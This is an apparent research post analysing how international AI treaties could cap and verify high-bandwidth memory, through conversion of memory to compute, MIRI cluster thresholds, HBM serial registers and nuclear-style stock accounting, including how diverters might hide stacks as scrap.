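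ASML's position is stronger, since no other company makes EUV machines. PauseAI notes that the machines have remote kill switches and that ASML needs Dutch permits to export them. Shutting the machines down remotely would take effect much faster than an export ban. It would also be drastic, because the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and PCs, and memory companies use EUV too.

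### The cost to phones and PCs

AI's demand for memory is already hurting other buyers. Smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) from the market research firm IDC. In December, IDC forecast that shipments would total 953 million in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that the firm also expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up from $586 in 2026, and PC shipments to fall to 227 million, the lowest since 2005.

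The decline in phone shipments is steepest for cheap models. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). IDC also expects regional differences, with shipments in 2027 falling 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and 3% in the United States (Bez Kabli, *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*, 2026). Counterpoint Research expects a milder global decline of 6%. A treaty that made the decline worse would lose support in the countries that have the least to do with frontier AI.

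HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same wafers. Samsung's Kim Taewoo said in September 2026 that HBM would take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20% (CNA, *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*). TrendForce also projects a share near 30% for the three big makers, up from 23% in 2026.

IFP distinguishes between two kinds of competition, "unit rivalry" and "capacity rivalry". Two products have unit rivalry if they need the identical part. For example, Nvidia's H200 and B200 use the same eight-layer HBM3E stacks, so Nvidia can switch stacks from one to the other without changing anything at the memory factory. Two products have capacity rivalry if they share factories or equipment. HBM and laptop memory have capacity rivalry, so a limit's effect on laptops depends on where in the factory it applies.

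Suppose the three makers produce 100 DRAM wafers, 23 for HBM and 77 for everything else, and a treaty cuts the total by 10. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that all three companies have said their strategies favor HBM. They would probably take the whole cut out of ordinary memory, which would fall by 13%. A cap on memory wafers could therefore raise the price of phones for years without reducing AI chip production.

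If the treaty instead halves the number of finished HBM stacks, up to 11.5 wafers become free. Using them all for ordinary DRAM would raise its output by about 15%. 卜 reports in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the gain in gigabytes would be larger than the loss. At that ratio, the wafer area needed for the 288 GB of HBM in one Nvidia B300 could supply ordinary memory for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

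Phone and PC buyers would probably not get all of it. Multiyear contracts and AI orders already tie up about half of the memory makers' available capacity, and IDC expects even the new capacity due in 2028 to go first to AI and servers. AI agents are also increasing demand for ordinary server memory, because they need more general-purpose processors alongside the accelerators. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from about one general-purpose processor for every four GPUs toward one for every GPU. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC's analysts doubt PC sales would rebound even if AI demand weakened. However, fewer accelerators would mean fewer servers built around them, which would also reduce demand for ordinary server memory.

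The savings would also shrink if designers responded with taller stacks. TrendForce reports that several may currently be leaning the other way, choosing eight-layer stacks over twelve-layer ones in 2027 so that the same supply of memory dies can equip more accelerators. A cap on the number of stacks would reverse that incentive, because each permitted stack would be more useful with twelve or sixteen layers. The cap would at least need to specify layers or gigabytes as well as stacks, though how much computing power a given amount of memory supports is a separate problem.

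Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of AI chip production to have relatively small effects on other industries. That expectation seems right for monitoring and for a cap on finished stacks, but it would be wrong for a cap on DRAM wafers.

### Which components to check against each other

Counts of two components make a good cross-check when they come from different companies, the ratio between the components is known, and few products other than AI chips use either one. HBM stacks and advanced packaging meet these criteria best. The memory makers keep one set of records and TSMC keeps the other, and both components go almost entirely into AI chips, so a gap between the two counts is hard to explain away.

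Even rough public estimates can reveal such a gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four big designers' chips account for all but about 38% of the HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2024. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect, but the estimate alone could not have proved it, because the remainder also includes unused capacity, HBM used by designers whom Epoch AI doesn't track, and error. An inspector with shipping records could ask where the stacks went. Scher and Thiergart propose such records for chip components, with a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and storage location, along with inventory audits.

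Processor wafer records are less useful for checking packaging records, because TSMC keeps both sets. Comparing them would catch mistakes more easily than deception.

The newest HBM offers another pair of records to compare. Every stack has exactly one base die, and SK Hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung Reportedly Ramps 4nm Capacity For Memory Chips*. TSMC's deliveries should slightly exceed the number of stacks that SK Hynix reports, because some dies are wasted or kept in inventory. If SK Hynix sold undeclared stacks to a packaging plant outside the agreement, TSMC's packaging records would not show the sale, but its base die deliveries might. The check is weaker for Samsung, which makes its own base dies on a line that also serves outside customers.

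These comparisons all assume that the memory factory has been declared. Sales records for bonders and via tools are better evidence of an undeclared factory, at least while the country depends on imported tools. If the records showed that a toolmaker had shipped fifty bonders to a company reporting no HBM production, inspectors would have a reason to visit, possibly a year or more before the first stacks appeared. EUV sales records could give a similar early warning of a new processor factory. A durable scheme would therefore compare the number of stacks with the number of packages every quarter and keep a register of machines to find undeclared factories.

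## Setting the limit: converting memory into computing power

An AI treaty that caps HBM would presumably aim to limit computing power, so its drafters need a way to convert memory into FLOP/s. The ratio of FLOP/s to memory varies about sevenfold among well-known accelerators and changes with each new chip generation.

### Stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth or wafers

Stacks are the easiest unit to count, but their capacity keeps growing. An H100 has five working stacks of 16 GB each. Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, has eight HBM4 stacks that hold 288 GB in total, or 36 GB each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. One million stacks would equip 200,000 H100s or 125,000 Rubins. But Nvidia rates Rubin at 17,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second), nearly nine times the H100's 1,980. The 125,000 Rubins would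 equal about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a cap of one million stacks would allow five and a half times as much computing power with Rubins as with H100s.

Counting gigabytes solves part of this problem because it accounts for taller stacks and denser dies. Nvidia went from 192 GB per GPU in its GB200 systems to 288 GB in the GB300 while still using HBM3E, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). A cap on the number of stacks would have missed that increase, even with a separate conversion rate for each HBM generation. But a gigabyte count doesn't measure the speed of the memory or the processor.

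The latest change of generation shows how far the units drift apart. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud company's product page, compares Rubin with the B200, an earlier Nvidia accelerator that also has eight stacks. Rubin has 1.5 times the memory and 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. Suppose a country has filled its cap with B200s and then replaces them all with as many Rubins as the cap allows:

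| Cap written in | Amount in one Rubin, relative to one B200 | Country's total 8-bit speed after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 1.0 | 3.5 times as high |
| Gigabytes | 1.5 | 2.3 times as high |
| Total bandwidth | 2.4 | 1.5 times as high |

Bandwidth does best because designers have to raise it roughly in step with arithmetic speed, or the extra arithmetic units will sit idle. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modeling machine learning hardware, expresses this by taking the longer of two times:

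T = max( operations ÷ (peak speed × η), bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth )

Here η is the fraction of the chip's peak speed achieved in practice. At full speed, Rubin can do about 900 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Writing text for a single user takes only about two operations per byte of weights, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Training uses each weight on thousands of words at once, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A bandwidth cap would therefore constrain running models more directly than training them.

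Bandwidth is also hard to inspect because it depends on both the memory stacks and how fast the accelerator drives them. Nvidia announced Rubin with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but its specification now lists 19.2 TB/s for the same 288 GB. An inspector can establish a stack's type and capacity from factory records, but would have to rely on a data sheet for how fast someone later runs it. US export rules use a bandwidth test to decide which memory products need a license, but setting a cap requires calculating a total as well as classifying each product.

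A cap on memory wafers would apply earliest in production, but wafer counts would be the least reliable to convert into computing power. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a 300 mm wafer could hold at most about 1,400 GB, enough for 17 H100s. Defects, partial dies at the wafer's edge and failed stacks all reduce that number. If a factory raised its share of working stacks from 80% to 90%, it would get an eighth more HBM from the same wafers, and an inspector counting wafers would not detect the increase.

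Gigabytes are probably the best unit for the limit, but the supporting records should list each stack's type, number of layers, capacity and rated bandwidth. Governments can then redo the conversion to computing power when the hardware changes.

### From gigabytes to FLOP/s

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the speed and memory of most of the accelerators below. It lists whole systems, so each figure here is the system's total divided by its number of chips. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA. All speeds are peak rates in 16-bit arithmetic.

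| Accelerator | TFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | TFLOP/s per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 3.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600 | 128 | 4.7 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 95 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 990 | 144 | 6.9 |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 8.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2,250 | 192 | 11.7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 13.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 28.7 |

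The last column also gives the computing speed that one million gigabytes would support, in EFLOP/s (10^18 operations per second). This ranges from about 4 EFLOP/s if all the memory is in A100s to about 29 if it is in TPU v6e chips. A million gigabytes is small by the industry's standards. It is enough for 12,500 H100s, while NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data center has about 12 million GB across 40,000 Rubins.

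A chip's age explains little of the spread in these ratios. The ratios for Google's three chips in the table range from 4.8 to 28.7, and the chip with the lowest ratio is newer than the one with the middle ratio. The GH200 is as fast as the H100 but has 80% more memory, which nearly halves its ratio. Designers choose how much memory to give a chip based on the work they expect it to do, and they could choose differently if a treaty gave them a reason to.

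A gigabyte cap would allow different amounts of computing power even if it covered only Nvidia's chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100, GB200 and Rubin all fall between about 12 and 14 TFLOP/s per gigabyte, but versions with more memory for their speed come out lower, the H200 at about 7 and the GB300 at about 9. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin reaches about 61, compared with about 25 for the H100 and about 26 for the B200. Eight-bit training was already the state of the art in 2025, according to *LLM training*, an online technical reference, so the 16-bit table increasingly understates the computing power a gigabyte can support. For training in 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's rating for Rubin works out at about 122 TFLOP/s per gigabyte.

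An authority can estimate total computing power much more accurately if it knows even roughly which chips hold the memory. It can multiply each chip type's gigabytes by that type's ratio of computing power to memory, then add up the results. If a register shows a million gigabytes of HBM, all of it in H100s, the total is 12.4 EFLOP/s. If the register is wrong and a tenth of the memory is in TPU v6e chips, the true total is 14.0 EFLOP/s, 13% higher. Without any register, the authority would know only that the total was between 4 and 29 EFLOP/s.

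Drafters who can't get such a list could assume the worst case. To guarantee that a country stays below 10 EFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, they would divide that limit by the highest ratio in the table and allow about 350,000 GB of memory. A country that owned only A100s would then be limited to about 1.4 EFLOP/s, a seventh of the intended limit. It would have good reason to object, or to switch to chips with more computing power per gigabyte.

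By the same arithmetic, equal memory caps would give the United States and China unequal computing speeds. With the same number of gigabytes, a country using Rubins would have about three times the 16-bit speed of one using Ascend 910Cs. The gap could reach thirteenfold if the first country worked in 8-bit arithmetic and the second could not (Rahman lists only a 16-bit speed for the 910C). China might accept a higher memory allowance as compensation, but negotiating that allowance would mean arguing about computing speed.

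### How memory entered the MIRI draft

Most rules for registering groups of chips have used speed alone. The US executive order of 2023, which lapsed in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The 2025 version of MIRI's draft agreement set a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s, but it was also based only on speed.

A threshold like that favors chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so the 2025 text would have left them unregistered, even though they have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times the H100s' 1,280 GB. The extra memory would help anyone trying to train a large model in secret across many small sites, because each site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold.

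MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change to the definition on April 9, 2026. The earlier text covered any set of AI chips or networked cluster with "aggregate effective computing capacity" above 16 H100-equivalents. The new text adds "or accelerator memory" and gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 GB (16 × 80). Chips still count as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has networked them to work on a task together.

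The last of those conditions already made secret distributed training illegal under the old text. MIRI saw enforcement as the weakness, because the owner of a small site that was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger. Under the new text, fifty unregistered A100s are a violation whether or not inspectors can prove what the chips were used for.

Rahman's paper appeared in May, after the announcement, but it still describes the draft as using speed alone and recommends the memory threshold as an amendment. The current draft has the new definition in Article II, but Article V, which contains the duty to register, still paraphrases the definition as "capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents" and doesn't mention memory, an inconsistency that a lawyer could exploit.

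Rahman's paper also contradicts itself about the limit. It proposes 1,280 GB, then says that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would have to register. The 4,000 is almost certainly a mistake. Seventeen chips with 80 GB each hold 1,360 GB, just over the proposed limit. The fifty A100s used to illustrate the problem hold 4,000 GB. The paper's table of countermeasures and the MIRI draft both use 1,280 GB.

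The rule is less clear about which memory counts. MIRI describes the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the definition refers to "accelerator memory". Rahman expects rendering farms to escape registration because they use GDDR, the ordinary memory of graphics cards, but that follows only if the rule counts HBM alone. Such a rule would also leave out accelerators that use other memory. The rule also leaves unclear whether the slower memory attached to general-purpose processors counts. A Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of it, alongside 20.7 TB of HBM4. An annex to the agreement would need to settle both points.

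### What the memory test would change

Training takes much more memory than storing the finished model, because the chips also hold a gradient for each parameter (another name for a weight) and the optimizer's running records. *LLM training* derives a figure of about 16 bytes per parameter from a 2020 paper. By that rule, 4,000 GB can hold a model of 250 billion parameters during training, and 1,280 GB can hold one of 80 billion.

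Rahman's simulator gives similar results. With the memory threshold, the largest model an unregistered site can hold falls from about 240 billion parameters (250 billion in the paper's results table) to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. MIRI said in April that training frontier-scale models this way would cost nearly twice as much, so either the estimate came down or it refers to a different size of run.

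A developer could keep training a small model for longer, but the returns diminish. Each amount of computing has a model size that uses it best, and the simulator discounts runs that depart from that size. In one of Rahman's results, a run of 10^25 FLOP on a 160-billion-parameter model is only as good as a run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP on a model of the ideal size. Splitting a larger model across several sites avoids that loss but adds others, because the sites must constantly exchange intermediate results.

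The 16-byte rule does not always hold, however. *MLSYSIM* notes that developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which requires extra arithmetic. They can also train a small set of added weights and keep the rest of the model fixed. This second method is better suited to modifying an existing model than to training one from scratch, so a memory threshold is probably weaker against secret modification of models that are already public.

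The new test also does little at the bottom of the range. In Rahman's results, the cheapest secret run just past the draft's 10^24 FLOP ban already stays within 1,280 GB at each site, and so do the largest runs in the table. The test would raise costs mainly for runs in between, from about the scale of DeepSeek-V3 to that of Llama 3.1-405B. Rahman rates its effectiveness as medium and values it largely because it supports other measures. Using more sites requires more purchases and more staff, any of whom might talk.

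Nobody has trained a model in this way at these scales. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B came out after the first version of the simulator and beat several of its assumptions, which suggests that secret training could be easier than the simulator first indicated. It could also be harder, because the simulator assumes unlimited fresh training data and a developer willing to risk discovery for up to two years. The broad finding that small sites can together pass the thresholds in existing laws looks fairly solid, but the fivefold and 50% figures are rough.

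The added burden on legitimate users seems small. Rahman notes that a standard eight-GPU server with 640 GB falls well below the threshold. A server with eight Rubins would hold 2,304 GB, but its owner would already have to register it under the old rule because it would have twice the permitted speed.

### Why two limits work better than one

H100s reach both limits at the same number of chips, since their ratio of speed to memory matches that of the limits, 15,840 TFLOP/s divided by 1,280 GB, or 12.4 TFLOP/s per gigabyte. Chips with a lower ratio reach the memory limit first, and chips with a higher ratio reach the speed limit first. The speed limit alone would allow 50 unregistered A100s at one site, and the memory limit reduces this to 16. For TPU v6e chips, the speed limit caps the number at 17. With only a memory limit, an owner could keep 40 of them unregistered, with the combined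 speed of 37 H100s.

Setting both limits also reduces what designers gain by adapting. They would respond to a speed cap alone by adding memory to each chip, and to a memory cap alone by building faster processors around the same memory or chips with no HBM. With both caps in place, changing the ratio of memory to speed in either direction only brings them closer to the other limit. This is as true of a national total as of a single cluster, but a national speed limit requires the register of accelerators that some advocates of a memory cap hope to avoid.

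The speed limit is also flawed, because the MIRI draft states it in two ways that can disagree. One is 15,840 TFLOP/s, and the other is 253,440 TFLOP-bit/s, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The two agree for the H100, which doubles its speed when the bits are halved, but Rubin more than quadruples its speed when it goes from 16 bits to 8. Three Rubins would fall below the first limit at 16 bits, while two would exceed the second at 8 bits. The first limit would therefore allow three Rubins, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 15 months at half their peak 8-bit speed. The drafters chose the threshold partly because they had calculated that 16 H100s would need two years for such a run, which seemed impractically long.

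### Why the limits have to come down

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year as algorithms improve. The cluster threshold would have to fall as fast to keep the same protection. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would reach about 5 after one year, less than 2 after two years, and less than 1 after about two and a half years.

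The memory threshold could probably fall more slowly. The best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so when the required compute falls to a third, the model shrinks to a little under 60% of its size. On that rough assumption, 1,280 GB would become about 740 GB after one year and 250 GB after three. The three-year figure is less than the memory of one Rubin.

Inspectors could not verify limits that low. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because lower ones become less and less feasible, though they say it might have to drop to 8. Either the United States or China could also block a lasting reduction. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower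 the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without approval from the Executive Council, where each country could veto it.

This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research on AI algorithms as well as chips, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. If the restrictions partly worked and progress slowed to 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes after corresponding with them, the threshold would take nearly seven years to fall to one H100. A single discovery could still make it fall sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by an estimated factor of about seven.

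A national cap on new HBM would be easier to lower than a cluster threshold, because governments could cut the yearly allowance without searching for smaller and smaller groups of chips. But if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a country that bought no new accelerators for two years could then use its existing stock to train a model that would have taken nine times as much hardware at the start.

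## Counting memory stacks from factory to installed chip

To enforce any limit on memory, inspectors would need to know how many stacks exist and where they are. This would require an initial count of the stacks already made and a record of each new stack as it moves from the memory factory to a data center.

### Declaring what already exists

On the first day, every company that holds HBM would declare how many stacks it has, of what type, and where. Most stacks are sealed inside accelerators. The rest are loose, either in the warehouses of memory makers and chip designers or at packaging plants.

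Nobody publishes the number of installed stacks, but dividing total memory bandwidth by bandwidth per stack gives a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s. Each stack provides about 1 TB/s in a B200 and about 0.67 TB/s in an H100, so the installed total is probably between 70 and 105 million stacks.

The loose stock is smaller but easier to divert, because a loose stack can go into any compatible accelerator. Nvidia alone held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory relates to GPUs and that HBM makes up about half the value of the GPU raw materials. It uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for an older type of HBM. A current HBM3E stack holds 24 to 36 GB (Siemens, 2026). On these figures, Nvidia's loose stock would be very roughly 2.5 to 5 million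 stacks.

A government that wanted a secret reserve could leave some of its stacks out of the opening declaration, and they would not appear in any later production record. To find them, inspectors would have to compare the declarations with several years of the memory makers' sales records. Every stack a designer bought should be in an accelerator it has sold, in its warehouse, or in its scrap records. Old scrap records are the weak part of this comparison because nobody was checking them at the time. Some stacks also went to buyers who might never join an agreement. For example, SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung sent about 7 million to Chinese companies in December 2024.

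Finding the accelerators themselves is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If those 4.5 million chips carry an average amount of memory, they contain 16 to 23 million stacks.

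Governments could account for more chips than Epoch AI can, since they can demand sales records that it can't see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. But an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. The sites in Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

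Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to establish where chips are, in which inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could start immediately if they let inspectors in. Accepting late declarations without penalty for the first few months would also make sense, because large companies do find forgotten boxes. After that, possessing an undeclared stack should count as a violation, however old the stack is.

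### The serial number inside each stack

HBM stacks carry an electronic ID that would help with all of this. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the industry standard, requires every stack to contain an 82-bit identification register. The register records the manufacturer (with codes for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), the place, year and week of manufacture, and a unique 34-bit serial number, which allows about 17 billion different values. Other bits give the memory's density, indicate whether the stack is eight dies high, and show which of its channels, the independent sections of memory, are working.

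The register remains readable after packaging. The processor can read it through a small test port at any time after start-up, even while the memory is in use, without disturbing the stored data, so an inspector could identify the stacks in a running server without opening anything.

Cadence, which makes chip design software, describes the test port as integral to HBM from the first generation through HBM3, and one of its HBM verification products supports the instruction that reads the identifier. Siemens dates the HBM4 standard to April 2025 and calls it a fundamental overhaul. A treaty should therefore require the same fields in HBM4 and its successors rather than assume they carry over.

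The identifier has some weaknesses as evidence. JEDEC designed it for engineers, and the register has no field for a cryptographic signature, so a cheat could copy a valid number. The inspector also receives the number through the processor, whose owner or designer might have altered the software to report a false one. Finally, the standard lets designers disable the test port by wiring two pins, and HBM can run without it.

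JEDEC defines a second port that lets the memory maker reach a stack without going through the processor, but connecting this port to the outside of the finished package is optional. Each memory maker also decides what the port can do. A treaty could require working connections in new accelerators, but existing ones couldn't be retrofitted.

Even so, the identifiers would make some kinds of cheating risky. If 1% of the accelerators at declared sites contained stacks missing from the memory makers' sales lists, inspectors who checked 300 accelerators at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance of missing them all would be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Copied identifiers are much harder to find by sampling, because inspectors have to read both copies. A random sample of 1% of all stacks would include both copies for only about one in 10,000 duplicated identifiers. Owners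 would need to report every identifier so that a computer could search the whole list for repeats.

Neither check can find a stack in a hidden data center. But if somebody later discovers the data center, the identifiers should show which company made the memory and in what week, and the sales records should show who bought it. A company that diverts stacks would therefore risk being identified for as long as the stacks are in use.

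The production date also helps test the opening declaration. In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. A stack dated six months after the count began would similarly undermine a claim that it came from old, forgotten inventory.

### Following each new stack

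New stacks pass through six places where inspectors or automatic meters could record them. Somebody already keeps a count at each one.

| Place | What to count | Who knows the number now | Commercial secret exposed | What could contradict a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory factory | HBM dies and base dies | Memory maker, and TSMC for some base dies | Share of dies that work | Via-tool logs, base die deliveries |
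| Stacking line | Stacks started, finished and rejected | Memory maker | Share of stacks that work | Bonder logs, the rejected stacks |
| Stack testing and shipping | Good stacks, by serial number and buyer | Memory maker, buyer | Each customer's orders | The receiver's records |
| Packaging plant | Stacks received, mounted and scrapped | Packaging company, usually TSMC | Packaging losses, launch volumes | Memory makers' records, processor counts |
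| Final testing | Working accelerators and the stacks in each | Test company, chip designer | Failure rates, product mix | Identifiers read from finished chips |
| Server factory and data center | Accelerators installed, moved and retired | Server maker, owner | Size and location of the owner's computing | Site inspections, power use |

The memory factory is the hardest place to start counting, because an inspector may have trouble telling HBM wafers from other DRAM wafers until the via tools have processed them. Each stack has one base die, so counting base dies is a better way to estimate how many stacks were started. Later in production, a meter on a bonding machine could count individual joints at Samsung and Micron, but it would reveal less at SK Hynix, which bonds in batches.

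The first reliable count comes when finished stacks are tested. By then each stack is a separate product with a serial number, and the manufacturer needs an accurate count to bill its customers. A country with only one team of inspectors per memory maker should probably station it at testing and have it make surprise visits to the stacking line.

Each time a stack changes hands, both companies would file a record. If SK Hynix reports sending 100,000 stacks to a packaging plant and the plant reports receiving 98,000, inspectors would know within days that something is wrong. To hide the difference, both companies would have to report the same false number. This protection disappears if the same company sends and receives the stacks, as Samsung would if it packaged accelerators with its own HBM. Such sites would need their own inspectors.

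The companies would have good reason to resist disclosing some of these figures. The most sensitive number in the table is probably the yield, the share of stacks that work, because it largely determines the cost of each stack and shows which of the three rivals is ahead. Total shipments are less secret, since market research firms already sell estimates of them. Inspectors could examine the yield data inside the factory and take away only a statement that the figures agree.

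Serial numbers allow a similar compromise. Each day, the factory would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list, from which they could not recover the list. They could later ask to see particular entries, and the fingerprint would no longer match if the factory had altered the list in the meantime. The factory could still have left stacks off the list, so inspectors would also need to pick stacks off the production line and check that their serial numbers are on it.

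### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The IAEA divides a country's nuclear plants into areas and keeps a separate account for each. Operators declare what material comes in, goes out and is on hand. Inspectors check samples of those declarations and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. At regular intervals they compare the records with a physical inventory and call any difference "material unaccounted for".

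The same calculation for HBM would be:

Unaccounted stacks = (opening stock + production + imports) − (exports + scrap + closing stock)

For a single factory or plant, deliveries in and out take the place of imports and exports. In an invented example, a packaging plant starts the quarter with 400,000 stacks and receives 6 million more. It ships 712,500 accelerators with eight stacks each, using 5.7 million stacks. It reports 170,000 as scrap and has 500,000 left at the end of the quarter. These add up to 6.37 million of the 6.4 million stacks it had to account for. The missing 30,000 are only 0.5% of the stacks received, but they would equip 3,750 accelerators.

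An HBM count should copy two practices from nuclear accounting. The first is to base the detection target on the amount a cheat would need. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with a 1% measurement error has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times that amount, so even a small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb. The second is to keep a running total of discrepancies. Honest mistakes tend to cancel out over time, so the total can reveal regular theft even if each quarter's loss is too small to attract attention.

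Counting HBM stacks should be easier than counting plutonium in one important respect. Finished stacks are separate objects with serial numbers, like the sealed fuel assemblies at a power station, so an honest count of them can be exact. A plant that dissolves spent fuel has to measure plutonium in liquids and residues, which always involves some error. The stacking line is closer to that plant, because the number of good stacks it produces depends on how many fail.

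Timing causes more trouble than measurement. An industry that uses 65 million stacks a year, with about eight weeks between packaging and shipment, has about 10 million in process at any moment. If one company closes its books a week later than another, that could create a false gap of more than a million stacks. Chip factories can't stop for an inventory, so every site would need to record each stack's position, by serial number, at the same agreed hour.

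### A small stock balance already in US law

US export rules already require a limited version of this comparison. Under BIS's license exception for HBM, a company may send some memory to a packaging plant for a chip designer in a restricted country. It must ship the stacks directly to the plant, not through distributors, and the only middlemen allowed are firms the plant has hired for freight or customs work.

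If the packaging company is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, its plant only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the right designer. Plants owned by any other company must return the finished chips to the memory exporter, which checks that they contain as many HBM units as it sent.

A gap of more than 1% counts as a "Red Flag". The exporter must then hold back the finished chips and stop sending memory to the designer or plant involved until it resolves the gap. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the gap. The report must give the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved and what the exporter has done to investigate.

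The rule shows that a government can write a stock balance into ordinary trade law, but its 1% tolerance fits packaging losses poorly. Epoch AI puts the success rate of TSMC's more mature form of CoWoS packaging at 95% to 99%, and the memory in a failed package is lost. If that is typical, an honest plant would exceed the limit much of the time. Exporters would get used to explaining red flags as scrap, and a thief could give the same explanation. An unusually efficient plant could also divert a little under 1% without triggering the rule.

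The exception also covers only memory with a bandwidth below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. An HBM3E stack delivers over 1,200 GB/s from a footprint of about 121 square millimeters, which is roughly three times the limit. *New BIS License Type C71*, a BIS notice, gives shipments under the exception their own code in the US export filing system, which creates another record to check. But most of the world's HBM travels from South Korea to Taiwan and never passes through that system.

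### Scrap is the best place to hide stacks

The simplest way to hide diverted memory stacks is to exaggerate the failure rate on the stacking line. A stack reported as broken is removed from inventory without anyone having to explain where it went.

Suppose memory manufacturers start 73 million twelve-layer stacks and 89% of them work (a 99% success rate per bonding step), giving 65 million good stacks. If the manufacturers report a yield of 85%, they declare only about 62 million and can hide 2.9 million, enough for more than 360,000 eight-stack accelerators. To justify the lower yield, they would only have to claim a success rate of about 98.7% per step, which an inspector could not dismiss as implausible from the paperwork alone.

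A stack that fails its first test might still pass after repair, or work in a slower product that doesn't need every channel. JEDEC's 2015 standard allows stacks with fewer than the full eight channels and provides a register that shows which channels work. It also lets engineers permanently repair faulty memory cells and connections by blowing tiny fuses. The accounts should therefore record a stack as scrap only after someone has destroyed it.

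Diversion is even easier to hide at the packaging stage, where a plant can report a working accelerator as a failure. Memory in a finished package can't be replaced, as Cadence notes, so a packaging failure can write off both the processor and its memory. A false report removes one processor and eight stacks from the books together, and the plant keeps a complete accelerator to sell. Comparing memory and processor counts would ordinarily expose stolen stacks, because the thief still needs processors, but here the counts still match.

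Packaging losses are large enough to hide diverted stacks. With 65 million stacks a year and losses of 1% to 5%, between 650,000 and 3.25 million stacks would legitimately be scrapped each year. A plant that reported a 5% loss but lost only 2% could hide 3% of the stacks it received.

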